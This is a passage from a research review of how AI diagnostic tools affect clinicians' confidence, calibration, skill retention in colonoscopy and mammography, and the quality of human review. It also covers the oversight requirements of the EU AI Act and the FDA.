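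A score such as 87% may be no more informative than the word "suspicious", even though it looks more precise. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* compared language models' ratings of their own certainty with how often they were right. The highest correlation was 0.124, where 1 would be perfect. One model, Grok, gave the maximum rating to 69% of its answers. Hedman and colleagues tested scores on clinicians, whose confidence rose from 4.0 to 4.3 when the scores were right. They did not compare the scores with a suggestion without a score, so the experiment cannot show whether the precise numbers caused the increase.

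Fluent text might have a similar effect. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* examined the model's answers about guidelines for bowel examinations and warned of wording that makes a recommendation sound more certain than the evidence warrants. The researchers did not study how the text affected doctors.

The effect of AI explanations on confidence is better tested. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a review, describes an experiment in which clinicians felt surer with an AI that explained its output than with one that did not, but were no more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* reports the same pattern. Its participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation increased their confidence but left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%.

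### Residents who became surer

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), a Romanian study, examined how agreement and reassurance affect doctors reading mammograms. Ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging read 112 examinations, rated each breast on the BI-RADS scale and gave their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they reviewed the same images with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas and reported no findings or low, medium or high suspicion. They could also see their first ratings.

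Residents changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, and average confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16. The share of readings that exactly matched the category chosen by two experts rose only slightly, from 46.6% to 47.6%.

The exact-match rate understates how much the residents improved. Of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough to biopsy, residents rated 82.3% the same way, up from 72.0%, with no increase in false alarms. Some of the extra confidence may therefore have been justified, but the averages cannot show whether residents became surer of their right readings or their wrong ones.

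In 325 readings, residents changed only their confidence. They had to choose a reason from a short list, and in 271 of these readings (83%) they chose trust in the AI over their initial judgement. In just 18, they reported that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. By contrast, when they changed the BI-RADS category, they gave an overlooked finding as the reason in 37% of readings and trust in the AI in 32%.

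The 83% probably overstates how often residents put the program's assessment above their own, since the only other choice was "other/unclear". No option fitted a resident who felt surer because the program's assessment matched hers. But even she would have been reassured by that assessment, without any new finding on the image. The residents also had more information than the program, which analysed only flat images, while they could also see layered, three-dimensional ones.

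The tool gave a clear result ("no findings") in 200 of the 325 readings. Residents changed only their confidence in 14% of these readings and in 16% of the rest. Most such changes followed clear results because clear results were more common. They are even more common in screening, so most changes in confidence there would probably concern people whom the tool had cleared.

The study's main weakness is that nobody reviewed the images a second time without AI, so residents might have become surer just from seeing the same images and their own earlier answers again. The examinations were also diagnostic rather than screening mammograms, although about half of the patients had no symptoms.

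### Influence that physicians did not report

The residents could name trust in the AI as a reason because they knew they had changed something, but physicians may not always recognise a tool's influence. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 American primary care physicians an invented case of a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The physicians judged whether the patient was a good candidate for treatment or referral, then saw an AI tool's recommendation and made a final decision. Afterwards, they stated whether they would have decided differently without the tool.

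| First judgement | AI recommendation | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not treat | Treat | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| Do not treat | Do not treat | 18.2% | 6.1% |
| Treat | Do not treat | 21.6% | 26.5% |
| Treat | Treat | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Two thirds of the physicians who first decided against treatment changed their minds when the AI recommended it, but only about a quarter acknowledged its influence. Some would have changed their minds anyway, as 18.2% did even when the AI agreed with them. The difference between the two groups is still 48 percentage points, more than twice the difference in how often they acknowledged the AI's influence. The figures are imprecise. The AI's recommendation to treat multiplied the odds of a change by about 9, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 28.9.

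Physicians understated the AI's influence in some situations but not all. When it advised against treatment they had favoured, slightly more of them reported being influenced than changed their decision. The researchers suggest that worries about legal liability might explain why physicians followed advice to treat and then played down its role. The physicians may have been unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it.

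Physicians can easily become overconfident if they do not notice that an AI tool has influenced their opinion. A physician who adopts the tool's opinion and remembers it as her own may then treat the tool's agreement as a second, independent opinion, counting the same evidence twice. Ryan and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their experiment cannot show how often this happens. The experiment also had no correct answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake.

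### Calibration with and without AI

Few studies have measured how AI changes clinicians' calibration. The best evidence that AI can improve it comes from Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*. Eleven British consultant radiologists each read 100 brain scans with and without an AI program. They predicted whether a tumour would light up after an injection of contrast dye, using only images taken without the dye.

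When the radiologists were right, their average confidence rose from 7.09 out of 10 without the program to 7.61 with it. When they were wrong, it fell from 6.39 to 6.12. For each extra point of confidence, accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points without the program and by 10.5 with it, close to the ideal of 10.

Much of the improvement may have come from the program being more accurate than the radiologists, which made disagreement with it a good reason for them to doubt their own readings. In cancer screening, where most flags are false, disagreeing with a flag is a much weaker sign that the radiologist is wrong. The study also found that radiologists with more years of experience were more confident without the program, but not significantly more accurate. It included only eleven people, so it could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy.

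Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found no such benefit. Their software highlights signs of autism in children's records and suggests a diagnosis, and they tested it with 21 clinicians, who made 84 decisions. The clinicians were more confident with the software, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.058), and their confidence stayed high whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

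The table compares the five studies that report both confidence and accuracy.

| Study | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruffle and colleagues | 6.9 of 10 | 7.2 of 10 | 70% | 74% |
| Roemer and colleagues (ChatGPT group) | 5.2 of 10 | 7.0 of 10 | about 46% | 77% |
| Hedman and colleagues | 3.9 of 6 | 4.2 of 6 | 64% | 75% |
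| Cîrlig and colleagues | 3.95 of 5 | 4.16 of 5 | 47% | 48% |
| Leroy and colleagues | lower | higher | 67% | 57% |

Confidence was higher with AI in all five clinical studies. Where accuracy also rose, greater confidence may have been appropriate, but it can still rise too far. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment in which AI improved general users' scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4. None of the five clinical studies took place in a working screening programme, so they provide little evidence about how sure clinicians should be when nearly everyone they see is healthy.

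Better-calibrated clinicians may gain more from AI tools. In Martin's analysis, radiologists were right in 90.1% of assessments without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy improved more. Calibration that was better by one standard deviation was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, about as large as the average benefit of the AI. But the result was no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration, so it needs confirmation.

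A hospital's rules about responsibility may also affect calibration. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 15 points in the control group. It was 38 points among physicians who had read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, and 4 points among those the system reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI.

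The figure of 4 points is surprisingly low. With only ten cases, physicians who correctly expect to be right 70% of the time would still have an average gap of about 11 points by chance. Every group had AI advice, so the experiment cannot show how the advice changed calibration.

### Losing confidence in a correct first judgement

UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* warns that AI may also lead doctors to lose confidence in their own diagnostic judgement.

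Some loss of confidence is appropriate when a reliable tool disagrees. *Factors influencing the effectiveness* found that wrong AI advice generally lowered people's confidence in their decisions. This could prompt them to look again, but it does harm when it leads them to give up a correct answer.

In the Swedish eardrum experiment, participants made 322 correct diagnoses on the three images with misleading scores before they saw the scores. After seeing them, they abandoned 174 of these diagnoses (54%). On the other images, when the scores supported a correct first diagnosis, participants still switched to a wrong one in 9% of cases.

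That 9% matters because people sometimes change their answers when they look at an image again, whatever the AI shows. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer, but in 33 of these cases the AI had agreed with their first diagnosis, so counting all 46 as harm from wrong advice would exaggerate the problem. In the Swedish experiment, the difference between 9% and 54% is probably too large to be explained by second thoughts alone. However, the three misleading images were also harder, and participants had been less sure of them from the start, so many may have had little confidence to lose.

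One of the cases in the German trial was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Of the 34 students in the ChatGPT group, 25 diagnosed her correctly before using the program and 18 afterwards. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood form of the disease. Only one student had chosen it at first, but 13 did after seeing its answer. Two students who had been right at first asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile form and then kept their diagnosis.

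## Loss of skill after working with AI

A clinician who has worked with a tool for months may do worse on the days when it is off. Deskilling is a decline in what clinicians can do without the tool after they have worked with it, so researchers have to compare unaided results from before and after:

deskilling = unaided performance before exposure − unaided performance after exposure

Overreliance, by contrast, affects performance while the tool is in use. A clinician can follow a tool too readily and still read as well as ever without it. The Nottingham readers missed more cancers when they used the program, but nobody tested them without it afterwards, so their results don't show whether they lost any skill.

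Doctors who are used to AI pointing out growths may search less carefully without it, even if they could still find the growths by trying as hard as before. A fall in their unaided results therefore does not prove that they have lost ability. A reminder might restore their effort, whereas lost ability would require retraining. Trainees who use AI from their first week may never acquire the skill. They have no earlier unaided results for comparison, so researchers have to compare them with trainees who learned without AI.

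Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where the usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Each extra percentage point is associated with a roughly 3% lower risk of interval cancer (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*).

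### Adenoma detection at four Polish clinics

In November and December 2021, four Polish clinics started using a program that marks polyps (growths that may be adenomas). The clinics were in a randomised trial, so the program then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the program arrived with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the start, when the doctors were still getting used to the program.

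Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before the program arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they did so in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

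Detection rates fell at all four clinics, but unevenly. At the clinic with the highest starting rate, detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. At the other three combined, it fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a change that could be due to chance. Regression to the mean probably explains part of the fall at the first clinic, since unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. It cannot explain the whole result, because it should have raised the rates at the clinics that started low, and those fell slightly too.

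The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the large or abnormal ones that are more likely to become cancer. They found an average of 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. They found cancer in six patients before and in eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest change, but the missing adenomas seem to have been mostly less dangerous ones. The 3% rule for interval cancer may therefore overstate the harm.

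### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison works only if nothing else that affects the result changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back.

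The patients' ages explain little of the drop in the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. The second group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate slightly.

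A change in the reasons for examination is harder to rule out, because the researchers did not know the reason for 37% of patients. In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those with symptoms. If a fifth of the Polish patients without a recorded reason had been under surveillance before AI was introduced, and patients with symptoms had taken their place afterwards, the detection rate would have fallen by about 2 percentage points.

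It is also unclear from the paper whether all patients in the later group were randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology. Even perfect randomisation would make the days with and without AI comparable only to each other, not to the previous autumn.

On the days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also less than the 28.4% before the program was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues think that the doctors' own detection had declined and the program made up part of the loss. They add that the same decline may have happened in earlier randomised trials, which would make AI look better than it is because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse. But the rates with and without AI would also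 both have fallen if the patients who came after New Year had fewer adenomas.

Even if the decline was real, reduced effort is a likelier cause than lost skill, because three months is a short time in which to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the program become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support, which fits this explanation. They also cite evidence that endoscopists' eyes travel a shorter distance while they use AI, but this does not show that the change lasts once the AI is off.

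In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who can rely on the program might spend less effort spotting polyps and more bringing the whole bowel wall into view. The Polish data cannot confirm this because the researchers did not measure how much of the wall the doctors inspected. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

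### Studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients evenly between the rooms, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked the doctors' results with a running total that shows whether detection is improving or declining.

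Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. It improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived, and did not change significantly among the others. But the researchers' conclusion concerns the trend after AI arrived. If detection dropped in the first few weeks and then held steady, performance could appear maintained unless they also compared it with the rate before AI. Doctors may also have improved through practice over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

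In a published exchange about this study, Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the group without AI. They suggest that the program distracts doctors with trivial growths. Such distraction would cause harm while the tool is on, which is a different risk from deskilling.

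The percentages in this exchange make the difference look larger than the counts do. The Japanese researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* reports high-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. The counts are 79 and 72, in groups of equal size. The percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, and the doctors found more small ones with AI. The cancer counts differ more clearly, at 31 without AI and 16 with it.

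The Japanese researchers argue that these cancers, with an average diameter of 20.6 mm, were too large for AI to affect whether a doctor found them, so the patients in the two groups probably differed. This is plausible, but it means matching did not make the groups fully alike. The finding on deskilling is less affected by this problem because it follows the unaided colonoscopies over time. The researchers conclude that studies of deskilling still differ too much for a definite answer.

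In the Norwegian trial, 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies each time. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them did better at the end than at the start and three did worse.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
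| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before AI, 648 after it arrived | 2,356 over three years | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal |
| AI use at the time of the unaided test | On other days | In other rooms | None |
| What doctors had to find | An adenoma | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline over time | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a temporary effect might already have worn off. A temporary effect would fit reduced effort better than lost ability. However, the Japanese doctors were also still using AI and showed no decline, so timing cannot be the whole explanation.

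Polyp size may matter too. If the Polish doctors mainly missed tiny adenomas, a measure that counts only polyps of 5 mm or more would not detect the same loss in Norway.

The Polish and Norwegian results also conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for detection after exposure to AI was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%. An odds ratio of 0.8 lies within the confidence intervals of both studies, so a moderate loss of detection remains possible.

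### Detection with the tool available

A large American study shows that doctors can detect adenomas in more patients while they have the tool. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) analysed over 334,000 colonoscopies in the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. AI devices went first to randomly chosen facilities. At the 42 facilities that had them, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At the 97 still waiting, it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%.

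The study did not measure unaided performance. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the researchers did not know whether a doctor had used the device in a particular colonoscopy. In a survey of 124 endoscopists, about three quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. The results after the devices arrived therefore mix aided and unaided work.

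These figures could hide a loss as large as the Polish one. Suppose doctors left the device off in a fifth of colonoscopies, and their adenoma detection rate in those procedures fell by 6 percentage points. The overall rate would be only 1.2 points lower, too little to notice in a rise of 4.2 points. Dominitz and colleagues write that the question of deskilling "remains undetermined".

But the study does help to test whether earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI. The comparison facilities had not yet received the devices, so their doctors could not have lost skill by using them. The net gain was still 4.9 points. This is smaller than the average of 8.1 points in the 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. One reason could be that doctors in those trials' comparison groups had lost skill by using AI. Another is that the American doctors did not always use the device.

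### Trainees and other kinds of screening

Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, in which trainees and less experienced endoscopists worked with or without AI. AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 7 percentage points. None of the trials tested the doctors later without AI, so they do not show whether working with AI teaches doctors to find adenomas on their own.

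Some doctors worry that AI keeps trainees from developing their own skills. An editorial on the American study, summarised in Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026), warned that AI could become a crutch and hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the AI away. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published with one by van de Sande and colleagues, argue that trainees who wait for the program's marks may never learn to search the bowel systematically.

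The most direct test so far is evidence against a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. Each then performed 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The researchers think that checking the program's frequent alerts, including the false ones, taught trainees to look more thoroughly.

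This difference rests on only six doctors, so it is less precise than the total of 6,000 patients would suggest. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to their training. Endoscopists differ widely even without AI. In Norway, the experienced doctors' rates ranged from 12% to 37% before they had used any. Three slightly better trainees in one group could therefore produce the whole difference.

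The Norwegian trial also included seven less experienced doctors. With AI, they found polyps in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9%. After AI was removed, the rate was 36.3%, but this was not a real improvement on the original rate once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. All seven had done at least 100 before the trial, so it provides little evidence about people who learn with AI from the start.

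There is less evidence from other kinds of screening. Sánchez reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning across medicine and found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. The mammography experiments in Nottingham and Cologne compared readings made under different conditions, but neither tested how readers performed without AI after using it for a long time. Radiologists could also lose practice because software takes over some of their readings.

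### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with AI in some periods and without it in others, in random order. But a loss of skill may last into the next period without AI and hide part of the difference between periods with and without it. A trial should therefore also include doctors who do not use AI until the trial ends.

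Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year. All the doctors would take tests without AI beforehand, every three months during the year, and some months after the AI group stopped using the tool. If the AI group's scores fell during the year but recovered soon afterwards, those doctors had probably made less effort. If the scores stayed low, the doctors had probably lost some of their ability.

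Two kinds of test would help to separate these explanations. The first would measure how well doctors find adenomas in recorded colonoscopies when they are trying and know that someone is checking their answers. The second would measure how well they find them in ordinary colonoscopies on days without AI. A fall in only the second would point to reduced effort. For trainees, Altal and colleagues also suggest measuring withdrawal technique and where the doctors look.

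Researchers would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. For a fall half as large, they would need about 3,400. The real numbers would be higher, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The American rollout was easily big enough, and researchers could have used it to answer much of the question if staff had recorded when the device was on. Repeating the rollout there would be hard, because the Veterans Health Administration has decided to buy devices for all its facilities.

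### If the tool is always available

A lost skill may not matter if doctors never have to work without the tool. In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, Dominitz compares such tools to blind-spot indicators in cars. Drivers may come to depend on the indicators and have more accidents without them, but the indicators might still prevent more accidents than that dependence causes.

A rough calculation supports this view. Suppose doctors' adenoma detection rate is 5 percentage points higher with the tool than it was before they started using it, and 6 points lower than before when the tool is unavailable. They would still do better on average unless the tool was unavailable for more than 45% of colonoscopies. An outage on one day in a hundred would barely change the average, although patients examined that day would be worse off.

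This argument holds only if doctors do better with the tool than they did alone before it arrived. The American doctors did, but the Polish doctors' rate was 25.3% on the days with AI, down from 28.4% before. If lost skill rather than different patients caused that drop, keeping the program on all the time would not have made up for the loss.

AI tools are also not always available. A tool may not work with new equipment, a doctor may move to a hospital without it, or a hospital may stop using it. Zhou reports that her own unit at Stanford stopped using one after a three-month trial because it did not raise the adenoma detection rate.

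The need to check the program is a better reason to preserve the skill than the risk of outages. If an update made the program miss more adenomas, doctors who could no longer spot them would be unlikely to notice. Developers also need experts to label images and test new versions. Not every doctor has to remain as good as before, but enough must be able to recognise the program's mistakes.

Some parts of the skill also matter more than others, because the program can mark only what the camera shows. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current devices do not warn doctors who have left part of the bowel wall out of view. The American study found no improvement in detecting sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also turn into cancer. Doctors who became worse at finding these would get little help from the program.

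Van de Sande and colleagues accept that doctors may practise some tasks less, as long as hospitals preserve the abilities needed when the tool fails or misleads, for example by scheduling work without AI. The Polish study left serrated lesions out of its detection rate and had no data on withdrawal time, so it cannot show whether the doctors lost a part of the skill that the program could replace.

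## When the clinician signs but the tool decides

A clinician can sign a tool's result without having judged the case herself. If she would have signed the opposite result just as readily, the tool has in effect made the decision, although she remains formally responsible for it. This is displacement of judgement, which Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) call "decision substitution" in *Automation complacency*. They suspect that vendors sell such tools as decision support, while busy clinicians adopt the recommendations with little or no checking.

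Unlike overreliance, displacement can occur even when every output is correct, because it concerns who made the decision. It often results from how a hospital organises the work, so even a careful clinician may be unable to prevent it.

One way to detect displacement is to imagine that the tool had given the opposite output for the same patient. If the clinician would have followed that output even when the images or records clearly pointed the other way, or if she never looked at them, the tool has displaced her judgement.

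### What a real review requires

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care, describes a shift in the clinician's role from making decisions to reviewing AI outputs as the "final filter". It warns that this works only if people review consistently and well, which they do not always do. A real review has at least five conditions:

1. The evidence about the patient is in front of the clinician, as well as the tool's result.
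2. She has time to examine it.
3. She could reach a conclusion from it without the tool.
4. She has the authority to disagree.
5. Nobody penalises her for disagreeing.

Janhonen and colleagues argue that using a recommendation amounts to decision substitution, whatever the vendor calls it, if no clinician could assess the factors behind the recommendation in a reasonable time. This is a little too strict as a general rule, because a radiologist who can examine the mammogram and decide for herself does not need to know how a program arrived at its score. The argument applies fully when she has no other way to check the result.

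*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, by Mansi and Riedl (2025), suggests that time pressure and fear of liability could lead physicians to defer to an AI. They interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary AI system for choosing drug doses. The physicians considered their own clinical judgement the best protection for patients, but worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a fast-paced hospital. Mansi and Riedl add that physicians who expect to be liable for disregarding an AI may hesitate to use their judgement. The study cannot show how common these worries are, because it relied on only ten interviews about a system that nobody had used.

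Even if all five conditions hold, a clinician may still fail to notice the tool's errors, as the Nottingham readers did. How much a review achieves depends on how many cases she examines and how many errors she recognises:

misses that remain = tool's misses × (1 − share examined × share recognised)

In the example of 10,000 people, the tool missed 14 of the 70 who had the disease. If a clinician examines half of the cleared cases and recognises half of the missed cases among them, between 10 and 11 misses remain on average. If she cannot recognise any, all 14 remain, however many cases she examines and signs.

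### Four cases

The table applies the conditions to four common arrangements.

| Case | Evidence in view | Enough time | Could judge unaided | Authority to disagree | No penalty for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist sees a low AI score first | Yes | Depends on workload | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A tool moves a patient to the bottom of a worklist | Only once someone opens the image | None before the tool sets the order | Yes | Only if staff can reorder the list | Probably |
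| A general practitioner approves a retinal grade | Yes, but he cannot interpret it | More time would not help | No | Yes | Partly |
| A doctor reads a diabetes risk report | Yes, for patients she selects | Depends on workload | Partly | Yes | Unknown |

The radiologist who sees a low score before she reads a mammogram comes closest to a real review. She has the image, the training and the authority to recall the woman. But she may lack time if managers plan her day assuming that low scores need only a glance. Recalling women despite low scores can also count against her, because it raises her recall rate and most of those recalls are false alarms. The score may also have influenced what she sees in the image, because she saw it first.

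When a tool moves a patient to the bottom of a worklist, a radiologist still makes the diagnosis, but the tool determines how long the patient waits. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray prioritisation in the NHS, found that some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding its interpretations. They pointed out that they knew the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed each X-ray in isolation. But they could use this knowledge only once they opened the X-ray, after the patient had already waited.

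A short delay may not matter in screening, but a backlog can turn it into a long one. Suppose 60 images arrive each day and radiologists read 50. If they always read the highest-ranked images first, the lowest-ranked could wait indefinitely. The people who chose the ranking rule and the staffing level have then made a decision about these patients without seeing them.

The general practitioner (GP) who approves a retinal grade fails the third condition completely. He may have the photograph and plenty of time to study it, but he cannot tell whether the program has missed early damage from diabetes. He can still check that the photograph belongs to the right patient, ask about changes in vision and refer someone whom the program has cleared. But his approval does not make the grade more accurate, so for that part of the decision the arrangement works like autonomous AI.

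The diabetes tool is harder to classify. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with a Taiwanese hospital, that estimates each patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year and sorts patients into three risk groups. When a doctor selects a patient, the system writes a report with recommendations from American guidelines and a disclaimer that the report is "for clinical reference only". Below the report, the doctor sees laboratory results and notes taken directly from the hospital's database, without processing by a language model.

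A doctor can do a partial review with these records. One sample patient is overweight and has an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.1%, which is in the prediabetes range. The doctor can see from this that he needs attention. But she cannot easily tell whether his risk over the next year is 4% or 8%, and the tool classes patients as high-risk only if their risk is at least 5.6%.

Despite their names, the accept and override buttons apply to the system's checks on its own report and do not change the risk score. These checks cover, for example, whether the report gives the same risk score as the prediction program and whether it quotes laboratory values correctly. A report that accurately repeats a wrong prediction can therefore pass them.

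When every check passes, the panel of results stays closed under a heading such as "Verified". In a test with 20 unsupported recommendations, the language model that checks them against the guidelines missed 4. For 3 of these it had returned "uncertain", which the system counts as a pass. A doctor could therefore see "Verified" above a recommendation that the model had marked "uncertain".

A larger gap concerns patients whose reports nobody opens. Shueh and colleagues tested the risk score on 4,982 patients. About 300 developed diabetes within a year, but only about 189 of them were in the high-risk group. If doctors opened reports for that group alone, the score would in effect have ruled out a closer look at the other 111 or so. The paper acknowledges the danger of over-reliance and offers the buttons as a safeguard, but does not test how doctors use them. The disclaimer only states who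 is responsible, so it does not help with any of the five conditions.

### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI, a category that includes most AI-enabled medical devices, to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

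Together these articles cover the authority and much of the competence a clinician needs for a real review. They set no minimum time per case and do not protect clinicians from blame when they disagree with the tool. They mainly require that oversight be possible. The word "effectively" gives regulators grounds to ask for more, but Article 14 does not require anyone to show that clinicians catch the system's errors.

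Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There is no comparable rule for a mammogram or a retinal photograph. Sánchez observes that a clinician can satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop" by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

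The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including most AI-enabled medical devices. For stand-alone high-risk systems on the Act's own list, the new date is 2 December 2027.

American law addresses this question in its definition of a medical device. Since 2016, that definition has exempted some decision-support software. One condition is that the software is intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but guidance cannot change the statute.

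That test concerns the software's intended purpose, so a program can pass it by explaining its recommendations clearly, even if a doctor with three minutes per patient never reads the explanations. The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance placed software for urgent decisions outside the exemption, partly because clinicians might not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Routine screening decisions are not urgent in this sense, but a clinician with a long worklist may have just as little time for each one.

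The exemption also excludes any software that analyses medical images, so mammography and retinal programs must meet the FDA's device rules. The independent-review test matters mainly for tools that work from health records. Like Article 14, it requires that a clinician be able to review the output but doesn't require her to do so.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

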